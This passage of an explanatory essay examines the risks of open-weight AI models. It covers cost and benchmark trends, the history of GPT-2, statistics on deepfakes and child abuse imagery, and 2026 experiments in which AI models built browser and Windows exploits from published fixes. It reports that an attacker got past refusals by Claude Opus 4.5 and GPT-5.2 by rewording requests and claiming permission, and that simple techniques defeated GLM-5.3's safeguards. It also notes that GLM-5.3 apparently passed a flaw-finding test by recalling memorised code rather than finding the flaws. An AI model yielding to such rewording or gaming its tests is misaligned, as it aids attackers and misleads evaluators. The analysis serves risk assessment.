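| Closed model | Cost per task | Later open model | Cost per task | Months later | Fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
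| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | 4 | 2.5-fold |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 | 5 | 45-fold |

At the rate that Gundlach and colleagues measured, a 45-fold fall in price would take about two years. Most of the price gap between Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro therefore probably comes from how the two companies design and price their models rather than from five months of progress. These are list prices, which may not cover costs. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) quotes analyst Robert Lea, who considers Z.ai's business completely unsustainable and expects growing use to increase its losses.

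A full attempt at "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, though V4-Pro got less far. Such long attempts cost little because a model keeps rereading its earlier work, and providers charge much less for text the model has already processed. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, lists GLM-5.2 at $1.40 per million tokens of new input and $0.26 per million tokens of repeated input. At those prices, a bill of $46 for 100 million tokens implies that more than four-fifths were repeated input.

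Running a freely downloaded model still takes a computer with enough memory. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, or weights, which fill about 750 gigabytes at one byte each. The best consumer graphics cards have around 24 to 32 gigabytes. Eight of the server chips that CAISI used for its tests could hold the model, which fits Toner's description of eight chips in a basement.

AI abilities reach home computers later. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models that fit on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. Epoch's 2026 scores allow a rough check. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model, scored 144.9 in February 2026. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had scored 147.3, so the smaller model was at least ten months behind. When compressed to half a byte per parameter, a common method that slightly reduces accuracy, a model of this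 size takes up about 18 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming card.

### Why nobody can recall a released model

Governments could keep track of early supercomputers, but a model's weights are a file, and every copy works as well as the original for as long as somebody keeps it. Hugging Face, the website where Z.ai published GLM-5.3, counted 410,074 downloads in one month. That overstates the number of users, because one person or program may download the file many times. Still, nobody could collect even a few thousand scattered copies.

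UK AISI points out that a developer who releases an open-weight model permanently gives up options that the operator of a closed model keeps, such as banning users, fixing a weakness in the safeguards or withdrawing the model. Users can also remove the safeguards, which were weak even in the unmodified GLM models. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an attack. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attempts.

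Z.ai tried to limit the danger by holding back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety work. According to eWeek, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay. Z.ai also said it would reserve sensitive features for building attacks for approved security partners. It can easily enforce that rule on its own service, but enforcing it on copies that other people run would be very hard.

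Open models are also appealing partly because they are permanent. A hospital that runs one privately doesn't have to send patient records to an outside company, and no supplier can change or discontinue the model its software depends on. A recall mechanism good enough to stop criminals would take some of this security away from everyone else.

### The same base model, two months later

Further training can add abilities to a released AI model, whereas an old computer's top speed is fixed unless its owner buys new parts. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 two months after releasing GLM-5.2. According to Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the page that accompanies the download, both versions use the same base model, the result of the long and expensive first stage of training. All the improvement came from post-training, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from feedback.

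| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Best closed model in Z.ai's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws (CyberGym) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| Building attacks on a browser engine (ExploitBench) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Building attacks within six hours (ExploitGym, 869 tasks) | 39 | 130 | 293 |
| Software engineering (DeepSWE) | 46.2% | 66.9% | 72.7% |
| Hard work at a computer's command line (Terminal Bench 3.0) | 4.6% | 28.3% | 34.6% |
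| Difficult exam questions, with tools (HLE) | 54.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |

Z.ai writes that hacking ability grew faster than the company expected as it increased post-training. The largest gains were in building attacks, where successes on ExploitGym more than tripled.

Most of these scores come from Z.ai itself, but outside tests also show improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). GLM-5.3 came second and GLM-5.2 fifth on FrontierSWE, an independent software engineering ranking, KrASIA reports.

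Z.ai did this work itself, with its own computers and an experienced team, so the result does not show that a criminal could do the same at home. But GLM-5.2's weights were already public, and any well-funded group could have continued training them specifically for hacking. A safety test done before release therefore shows only the minimum a model can later do. UK AISI says its tests probably slightly understate what open models can do, because its staff made no special effort to get the most out of them.

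### Do cheap models catch up?

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, a working paper by MIT researchers Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson, argues that models trained on small budgets will eventually perform nearly as well as the best (summarised in MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, *AI*, 2026). It compares two hypothetical developers that each spend $1,000 on training in the first year. One increases its budget 3.6-fold every year, while the other, the "meek" one, spends $1,000 every year.

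The argument depends on diminishing returns. Training reduces a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Part of the loss is unavoidable, because text is partly unpredictable, and the avoidable part shrinks roughly as a small power of the computing used. Since the price of a fixed result falls about fourfold a year, the meek developer's effective computing still grows fourfold a year. The leader's grows 4 × 3.6 = 14.4-fold. If the avoidable loss is 1 at the start and the power is about 0.15, which is close to published estimates, then after *t* years

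gap = 4^(−0.15*t*) − 14.4^(−0.15*t*).

| Years | Meek model's avoidable loss | Leader's avoidable loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.0003 | 0.02 |

The gap widens for three or four years, then shrinks because the leader has almost nothing left to gain. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson also find diminishing returns to computing used to run a model. They note that commercial models with fixed running budgets seem to be converging quickly, but call this evidence sparse.

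The same table can support the opposite conclusion. After ten years the meek model has about seven times as much avoidable loss as the leader, and that ratio keeps growing. A difference in loss too small to notice in a short answer may determine whether a model can finish a long task. In an invented example, one model makes a fatal mistake in one action out of 100 and another in one out of 700. The first would finish a 200-action task 13% of the time and the second 75%. Loss is not the same as a rate of fatal mistakes, and real models can often recover from errors, so the example shows only that models can converge in loss without converging in what they can do.

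Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson name two cases in which their conclusion might fail. First, in contests between opponents, a small advantage can decide the outcome, and the side with fast-growing computing may keep pulling ahead until both play almost perfectly. Second, models may learn from synthetic data, or choose what to learn from, and so go beyond imitating human text. The post-training behind GLM-5.3 used synthetic practice environments, so the simple curve may already be a poor guide to progress. If so, a rich developer could buy more practice than a poor one, but a follower could also improve quickly from a cheap starting point, as Z.ai did.

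Open models have been roughly three to ten months behind the frontier since 2025, with no clear trend, and some of the apparent changes in the lag come from changes in the tests. According to The Decoder, CAISI's record since early 2025 shows American and Chinese models both improving at hacking, with the Chinese models still behind. If both sides improve at the same speed, a constant lag in months also means a constant gap in ability.

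## AI abilities once feared and now common

Some AI technologies that people warned would be misused are now old and nearly free, including GPT-2, open models as good as GPT-4, image generators and voice cloning. We can therefore compare the warnings with what happened.

### GPT-2 and its staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. It wrote a reasonable passage about half the time on familiar subjects but did much worse on technical ones, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed the misuses that worried OpenAI: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake social media posts, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up money or passwords). OpenAI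 withheld the full model and published a version about 8% of its size.

Howard (2019) reports in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that the reaction from language researchers was largely negative. Many thought GPT-2 was nothing special and suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity.

OpenAI then released larger versions in stages so it could look for misuse between releases. Partners at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from three of the versions.

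| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The small increase from 6.72 to 6.91 made OpenAI more willing to publish the full model. Other results were more worrying. In one group of readers, 72% judged GPT-2's news articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles, though a person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train the model further to write propaganda for their ideology. But when OpenAI published the full version, it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, only some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing. It admitted that it could not be aware of every threat.

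Secrecy would not have lasted long in any case. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. According to a note by the programmer Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), the original training run cost about $43,000. By January 2026, Karpathy could reach the same average score as GPT-2 on 22 tests in three hours for about $73, and his nanochat project has since cut the cost to about $48. The fall to $73 was about 2.5-fold a year, slower than the estimated fourfold for language models in general, but almost anyone can now afford to train a model at GPT-2's level.

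### Why GPT-2 stopped being frightening

Better defences explain very little of it. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but considered this too low to use the detector alone. Suppose a program wrote 1% of a million posts, and the detector also wrongly flags 5% of human-written posts. It would flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human ones, so about five in six flags would be wrong. OpenAI thought a useful detector would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time, and it expected larger models to make detection harder.

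The fear about GPT-2 was partly premature. For some months it was close to the best text generator that anyone could download, yet hardly anyone seems to have misused it. Spammers can't have been using stronger models instead, since they did not have them yet. Flooding a website with rubbish takes text that is cheap and good enough, but GPT-2 needed too much supervision and was awkward to use. Clark (2024), who helped write the 2019 announcement, admits in the retrospective *Import AI 375* that OpenAI had imagined an attacker as skilled and well funded as itself. Few such attackers exist. Clark thinks misuse grew once there were simple interfaces such as ChatGPT.

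Clark writes that everything on OpenAI's 2019 list did happen, but mostly with much better systems that came out far later, and that the effects have so far been less serious than OpenAI expected. The most disruptive use has probably been producing low-grade content to make money online, which OpenAI did not list.

GPT-2 is harmless today mainly because anyone who wants to misuse a language model would choose a better one. That is reassuring about GPT-2 but much less so about machine-written text, because phishing gangs now have those better models.

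### Open models as good as GPT-4

People made a similar argument after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without publishing its weights. Later that year, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, argued that openly releasing some highly capable models expected soon might carry risks extreme enough to outweigh the benefits. They did not set the threshold for danger at GPT-4's level, though others in the debate set it near there.

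Open-weight models passed GPT-4 long ago. In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version roughly matched GPT-4 on many standard tests. In August 2025 OpenAI released open-weight models that were better than GPT-4 at reasoning. GPT-4 answered about 39% of the GPQA science questions correctly, while GLM-5.2 answered 91%.

There is some evidence of harm from open models at or above this level. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware that used an open-weight model from Alibaba to turn written descriptions into commands for collecting files from infected computers. The team linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to the Russian hacking group APT28. This was a real attack, but the model probably added little, because a competent programmer could have written those commands in advance. Criminals have also sold chatbots with no safeguards, some built on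 open models.

There is no public evidence that these models have caused a catastrophe or a large rise in crime. This is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem, because a phishing email doesn't show which model wrote it and nobody monitors downloaded models. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights, but recommended that the government keep collecting evidence in case that changed. Earlier that year, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues found that existing research was too thin to show how much risk open models added beyond that of search engines and ordinary software.

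In the Interconnects article *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes that the waves of alarm over GPT-2 and GPT-4 both "came and went", which he attributes partly to bottlenecks. Many people expected disinformation to be the first serious harm from open text models, but a propagandist with unlimited text still needs accounts, an audience and a reason for anyone to believe it. Phishing has similar limits, since email filters check the sender and the links as well as the prose. Existing defences probably did more here than they had against GPT-2, and better models have again replaced the feared ones for anyone who can get them.

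### Sexual images and children

Lambert writes that open image models, by contrast, are already well past their first red line, because they let people make sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake images of real people, without consent. Face-swapping tools had already allowed some of this. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) reports that the open-source diffusion models of 2021 and 2022, which build a picture by gradually removing random noise, enabled misuse by people with no technical expertise.

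The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and gets it taken down, has counted AI-generated cases since 2023. Its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives 8,029 criminal images and videos for 2025, from 491 reports. The total rose by only about 14% from 2024, but the number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443. By subtraction, still images fell by about a third, from about 7,000 to 4,600. The IWF's analysts think that offenders may have switched to video as open-source video models appeared.

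The number of stills then rose again. The IWF assessed 6,310 in the first half of 2026 (Pandey 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). That was 40% more than in all of 2025, though the increase looks steeper because 2025 was a low year. Even so, the six-month total was nearly as high as the total for all of 2024.

These counts include only what analysts found, which depends on where they look and what the public reports. Analysts cannot follow material behind a paywall. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated child sexual abuse*, they also record an image as AI-made only if its source or metadata (the information stored with a file) suggests this, so they will sometimes log a convincing fake as a photograph. The true total is almost certainly larger.

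American figures need even more careful reading. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, which takes reports of suspected abuse from technology companies and the public. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 4,700 AI-related reports for 2023, 67,000 for 2024 and 1.5 million for 2025. The 2025 reports break down as follows.

| AI-related reports to the CyberTipline, 2025 | Number |
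|---|---|
| From Amazon AI Services, with nothing investigators could act on | 1.1 million |
| Users applying AI to an existing abuse file, without a text prompt | over 145,000 |
| AI involved, but unclear how | over 133,000 |
| Users trying to generate material from an uploaded file and a prompt | over 30,000 |
| Abuse material that companies found in training data | over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made material | over 7,000 |
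| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | over 3,000 |

(The rows add up to slightly less than the total. Another NCMEC version of the page puts the unclear group above 200,000, which fits better.) Fewer than one in 100 of the 1.5 million reports was about a user who had clearly made or kept an AI-made image, so the total is not a count of such images. Reports also rise when companies start looking. Still, NCMEC staff labelled more than 158,000 files as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, and the centre knows of more than 275 children whom offenders directly victimised in this way in 2024 and 2025. In many of these cases the offender was someone in the child's life.

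Surveys of children don't depend on who is looking for the images. From such surveys, UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, estimated in February 2026 that people had turned images of at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries into sexual deepfakes within a year. Report Remove, a British service that children can ask to block sexual images of themselves, received 420 reports of images that the child believed to be fake in the first half of 2026, against 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of these images may have been made with ordinary photo editing rather than AI.

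### Adults, and a model that its owner could restrict

Most sexual deepfakes of adults show women, and nobody keeps an official worldwide count. The largest recent episode involved a closed model. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X asked xAI's chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised pictures in 11 days. It counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, and did not establish how many pictures showed real people who had not consented.

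Within weeks, xAI responded to pressure from several governments by restricting what Grok would do with photographs of real people. Developers cannot impose such restrictions on copies of an open image model that people have already downloaded.

### Cloned voices

A cloned voice is synthetic speech that sounds like a particular person. *Import AI 377* (Clark, 2024) describes a Microsoft system, VALL-E 2, that could clone a voice from a three-second recording. Microsoft did not release it, but the startup Coqui had already published a tool in 2023 that needed about six seconds. As with GPT-2, one company's decision to withhold a system had little effect on what other people could get.

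Criminals use cloned voices to pose as a relative in trouble or a manager who needs an urgent payment. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants, including the apparent finance chief, were fakes. In May 2025, the FBI warned that people were sending AI-generated voice messages impersonating senior American officials.

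The FBI's complaint centre first counted AI-related fraud separately in its report for 2025, which recorded about 22,000 complaints and nearly $900 million in losses, roughly 4% of all reported losses. These figures cover every use of AI, from fake investment adverts to cloned voices, so they overstate voice-cloning fraud. They also leave out people who never reported the crime or never realised they were talking to a machine.

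### Why these harms persist

A cipher's user can change the key, but a woman whose classmates have her photograph cannot change her face. Her likeness is close to a fixed target. The offender has no limiting input to find either, because the model is free and the photograph is often public. IWF analysts found that a single reference image is often enough, as Desmarais (2026), in *Infinite violations*, reports. (The most elaborate material is different. Its makers use powerful hardware and methods that can take months to master.)

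Better detectors would do almost nothing for a schoolgirl in a fake sexual image, because it humiliates her even if everybody who sees it knows it is fake. They would be more useful to a newspaper trying to avoid a forged photograph of a politician. The remaining options for protecting victims are to punish offenders and remove the images. Britain has made it a crime to adapt an AI model to produce child abuse images, and the US Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove non-consensual sexual images, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. These measures can shorten the time an image circulates, but somebody has usually seen it before it is removed.

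Calls that fake a familiar voice are easier to defend against. A company can require staff to call back on a known number before paying, and a family can agree on a password. Both precautions cost almost nothing, but millions of people have to adopt them before a fake call comes and remember them while frightened. The same difficulty kept naloxone from reaching people who needed it.

Newer models have displaced older ones here too, and offenders adopted the open video models of 2025 almost at once. Newer models add realism and video, but the old image models, unlike GPT-2, were already good enough that an offender with only a 2023 model could still seriously harm someone.

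### From weak models to strong ones

None of these systems could have killed thousands of people, so their history is little evidence of how much damage future models could do. GPT-2 and GPT-4 had a low *D* (damage per successful attempt), and we could watch them for another decade without learning the *D* of a model that can break into a power company's network on its own.

Past releases without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the next release is safe, even if all the models were alike. If each release had a 26% chance of causing a catastrophe, ten releases in a row would still pass without one about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). The next model can also do things the first ten could not, so their record is even weaker evidence about it.

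The old cases are more useful on the other factors. They show that several groups will copy a withheld model within months, that criminals wait for convenient tools, and that a harm can persist for years after it becomes widely known. These patterns don't obviously depend on a model being weak, so they should probably hold for GLM-5.3 and for whatever open model eventually matches Claude Mythos.

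### Counting the false alarms

GPT-2 does not prove that warnings about AI are always wrong. OpenAI's 2019 announcement also warned that synthetic images, audio and video were making deception cheaper, and that warning has held up. Lambert, who generally defends open models, concedes in Interconnects that hacking ability may be the point at which releasing text models becomes morally grey.

A warning can also be worth heeding even if it will probably turn out to be false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that delaying a release costs its users $10 million and has a 5% chance of preventing $1 billion of harm. The expected saving is $50 million, so the delay is worthwhile, even though 19 out of 20 such warnings will turn out to be false.

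That calculation assumes the delay works and the 5% is more than a guess, and Clark doubts both in GPT-2's case. Clark suspects holding the model back encouraged others to build and publish equivalents, partly to prove OpenAI wrong, and says people in AI have a poor record of predicting when a harm will come and how bad it will be. Clark also regrets that OpenAI ran too few experiments. For example, it tested whether readers believed GPT-2's fake news but warned about impersonation without testing it.

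## Hacking: a target that defenders can change

Once a company fixes a flaw in its software and users install the fix, attacks that rely on the flaw stop working. Cities and human bodies cannot change like that. In April 2026 Anthropic judged one model's hacking ability too dangerous to sell widely. Less than five months later, anyone could download a model with something close to that ability. The events of 2026 are the best evidence so far on whether defenders can change software fast enough when attackers' tools become this cheap.

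### April: a head start for defenders

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general sale. It gave selected companies and software maintainers access through Project Glasswing, a programme with up to $100 million of free use, so they could find and fix flaws in their own products before attackers had a similar model.

An attacker has to find a flaw and then build an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do something the software's owner did not intend, such as reading private files. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on both skills. In an index of about fifteen hacking tests, most of which measure exploit building, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which some sceptics considered as good as Mythos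 Preview, was about three months ahead. Their view was understandable, because several early comparisons used a weaker version of Mythos Preview or tests on which both models were already near the maximum score.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, also reports a large improvement. The model solved 73% of expert-level tasks, and no model could solve any of these before April 2025. It was the first model to finish a simulated company attack called "The Last Ones", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The result therefore supports the claim that Mythos Preview could take over a small, badly defended network once someone had given it a way in, but it provides little evidence about well-defended networks.

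It is harder to tell how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws entering the public record was about 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April and 3.6 times in May. Companies usually publish a flaw when they release its fix, so these figures are also a rough guide to how many flaws they repaired. Fasano and colleagues put the total for Glasswing at more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, but that figure counts flaws found rather than fixed.

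Some of this increase came from the extra money. Glasswing's members were searching much harder than before, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The startup AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview, though recognising a known flaw is easier than finding an unknown one. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers but said it had found no new types of flaw.

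The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had the least to gain from Mythos Preview. Few programs have been checked as heavily as curl, and its maintainers had already run several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. This fits Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, which predicts that once defenders have found nearly all of a program's flaws, a better tool will help neither attackers nor defenders much.

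### How a fix can help attackers

Publishing a fix can help attackers, because anyone who compares the old and new versions of a program can see roughly where the flaw was. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users. During that time, attackers can learn about a flaw that is still present on most people's machines.

Turning a fix into an exploit used to be slow work for specialists. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reports that of 25 flaws the security firm Mandiant analysed in 2020, 16 took attackers a month or more to exploit. The WannaCry worm began spreading around the world in May 2017, 59 days after Microsoft published a fix for the flaw it exploited.

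Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, measured how much faster AI can do this. They gave Mythos Preview 18 recent security fixes for the part of Firefox that runs web pages' code. The model built working exploits for eight of the flaws in about 12 hours. It finished the first in under an hour, 18 days before Mozilla released the version of Firefox that contained the fix. Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic sold to the public, built two. The test ran this part of Firefox without the browser's other protections, so a real attack would have been harder.

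Mythos Preview then did the same for 21 fixes to Windows, whose source code is secret. It produced eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, for $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, and the model could at least trigger 13 of those 14. Microsoft based its ratings on what human experts could do, so they are probably too low now.

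An exploit built from a published fix is useful for roughly the patch gap minus the time spent building it. The median gap for the 18 Firefox fixes was 19 days, which Xiao and colleagues consider fast for the industry.

| Time to build the exploit | Useful life with a 19-day gap | With a 7-day gap | With a 1-day gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | None | None | None |
| 2 days | 17 days | 5 days | None |
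| 12 hours | 18.5 days | 6.5 days | 12 hours |

A 19-day gap was safe when attackers needed a month, but it is far too long when they need two days. Mozilla has since moved from monthly to roughly weekly small updates, which should bring its gap closer to seven days. Users who delay restarting Firefox add to all these figures, because it downloads a fix automatically but applies it only after a restart. The figures also leave out the time attackers need to choose victims, reach them and avoid detection.

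### August: an open model gets close

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, with the weights to follow after its two-week delay. The company trained the model to find flaws by having it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Z.ai also said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, in products including the core of the Linux operating system. It offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

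Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's argument that strong defensive tools should be available to open-source software developers and small security teams, not only to a few companies with closed models. Safeguards that cannot distinguish investigators from attackers hinder both. Hugging Face, for example, had used the earlier GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in involving OpenAI's models after leading American models refused to help.

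Others were alarmed, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who warned publicly on 17 August about open-weight models with hacking skills at or near the frontier. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai still published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify them for almost any purpose.

Fasano and colleagues, who compared how well GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview build exploits, also found that the simple tricks that got past GLM-5.3's safeguards never worked on Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers and governments distrust open models, so one should not rely on its comparison alone. CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 first only among open-weight models, which does not show that it matches Mythos Preview.

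Irregular's test suggests that it was still behind. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, GLM-5.3 refused none of the 13 simulated attacks. The three that it completed at least once make up 23% of the scenarios. Epoch AI lists results for closed models on Irregular's test as the share of all attempts that succeeded, which was 29% for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3's share of successful attempts cannot be above 23% and is probably well below it, unless it succeeded every time in those three scenarios. (Irregular may have changed the set of scenarios between the two tests.)

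In a separate Irregular test, researchers planted flaws in well-known open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model had used its memory of the original code, which could help it see what had changed. Real flaws are usually already in the code the model has memorised, so memory would not help in this way. The test therefore probably overstates how well GLM-5.3 finds flaws that nobody knows about.

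Glasswing's members had about 20 weeks between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Even if every fix had been ready on the first day, a little over half of the systems vulnerable in April would still have been vulnerable at the end of that period, given the 159-day half-life that Empirical Security measured.

### October: Firefox fell and Chrome held

Researchers at Epoch AI then tried GLM-5.3 on complete, up-to-date browsers. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a set-up meant to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with limited money. For each new version of Firefox, the model had up to 48 hours and could use only information that was public on the day of release, including fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped.

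GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Just opening the attacker's web page would have let the attacker read files on the user's computer, including saved passwords. Each version cost about $1,000 to attack, but the researchers first had to build a realistic test environment and run many trials, which brought their total spending on Firefox to more than $100,000. They told the model that the work was a security exercise, and no provider, including Z.ai, refused or blocked anything.

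The whole project cost an average of at least $17,000 for each of the six versions. But an attacker pays for most of the preparation only once, and attacking 52 weekly versions at $1,000 each would cost $52,000 a year, which is a lot for a teenager but very little for a ransomware gang.

The same approach failed against Google's Chrome, although Ament and colleagues also spent about $100,000 on the Chrome attempt. Chrome's other layers of protection were probably harder to get through. Google has spent heavily for years to make sure that one flaw in Chrome is not enough to take over a computer. Update speed probably doesn't explain the difference, since both browsers now get weekly updates.

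Ament and colleagues warn that their failure is not strong evidence that Chrome is safe. Better instructions or a stronger open model might have succeeded, and Moonshot planned to publish the weights of its newer Kimi K3.1 Pro within days. Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu, égale presque Claude* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, a lighter version of GLM-5.3 built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40. Le Fil IA is an AI-written news service that publishes without human review, so its claim needs caution. The two results could both be right if Anthropic used an older version of Chrome with a known flaw, which would be much easier to attack.

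The experiment suggests that how well changing software protects its users depends on how much its developers have changed it. Both browsers change every week, but an attacker with GLM-5.3 and a modest budget could keep up with Firefox and apparently not with the other. Mozilla had used Mythos Preview, probably the stronger model, through Glasswing, but an unpublished flaw still remained for the attacks to use.

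All the attacks on the most recent versions combined that unpublished flaw with a newly fixed one. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159, released on 27 October. This one repair broke the attacks on several versions, and distributing it to some 200 million users cost Mozilla almost nothing extra. Like a longer cipher key, the repair added more work for attackers than for defenders, although it protected against only one flaw. It also depended on the researchers reporting what they found, which a criminal would not have done.

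### PHP2Shell and the October wave

PHP2Shell, which became public in late October, is a set of critical flaws in PHP, the programming language that most websites run on. A fix for PHP cannot spread as automatically as a browser update, because somebody has to install it on each server. That may be a hosting company that looks after thousands of sites or a shop owner who hasn't thought about the website in years.

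PHP2Shell was part of a wave of disclosures, including one at GitLab, a service where companies store and build their software. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) says the wave became known as "Black October" and cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the specialists who respond to break-ins were overstretched. He takes the strain as a sign that the system was working. It may also be a warning, because AI can find flaws faster than a limited number of people can repair them.

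There is little public evidence of damage, and a large number of disclosures does not imply a large amount of it. At the end of October, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals amid suspicions that hackers had stolen billions. Lambert points out that the crypto industry was losing money to hackers long before AI could help them, which makes it a poor indicator of damage from AI. In August, researchers at the security firm Dream reported an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents. Neither case shows that a GLM-5.3-level model enabled an otherwise impossible attack.

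The clearest evidence of harm involves older models. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a young man who broke into at least 14 companies using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which were at the frontier in late 2025. Researchers at OALABS obtained his working files. He often gave the AI only vague instructions, and it looked for weaknesses, wrote the exploits and collected the data. He carelessly edited his CV, which had his full name on it, on a computer he had hacked. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request as a violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. He got past each refusal by rewording the request and insisting that he had permission.

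Uren thinks the same man could now do this with an open model on his own computer. It was routine hacking of ordinary companies, and last year's AI was good enough for it. Better models don't make old ones less dangerous for attacks like these unless the victims' defences also improve.

In April, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) predicted that attacks on known but unpatched flaws would increase within months, raising the risk of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure. The Firefox experiment shows that such attacks became cheaper. The large-scale disruption had not happened by the end of October, when Lambert wrote that the chaos was confined to people running large digital products.

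### Would an open Mythos have been "fine"?

A few weeks before the October wave, Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview's weights in April. He thought incidents would clearly have risen, but through existing trends speeding up rather than a sudden jump. His main evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos Preview's level, its weights had been public for over a month, and little seemed to have changed.

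Lambert was answering strong warnings from April. Anthropic had written that if such abilities spread, the fallout "could be severe" for economies, public safety and national security. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, had said it would be "an actual disaster" if the model reached criminals or hostile states. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted chaos as attackers got new exploits for essentially all software. Lambert considers Mowshowitz's warning the most reasonable of the three, and complained that the stronger language had led the US government to think of the model as a weapon.

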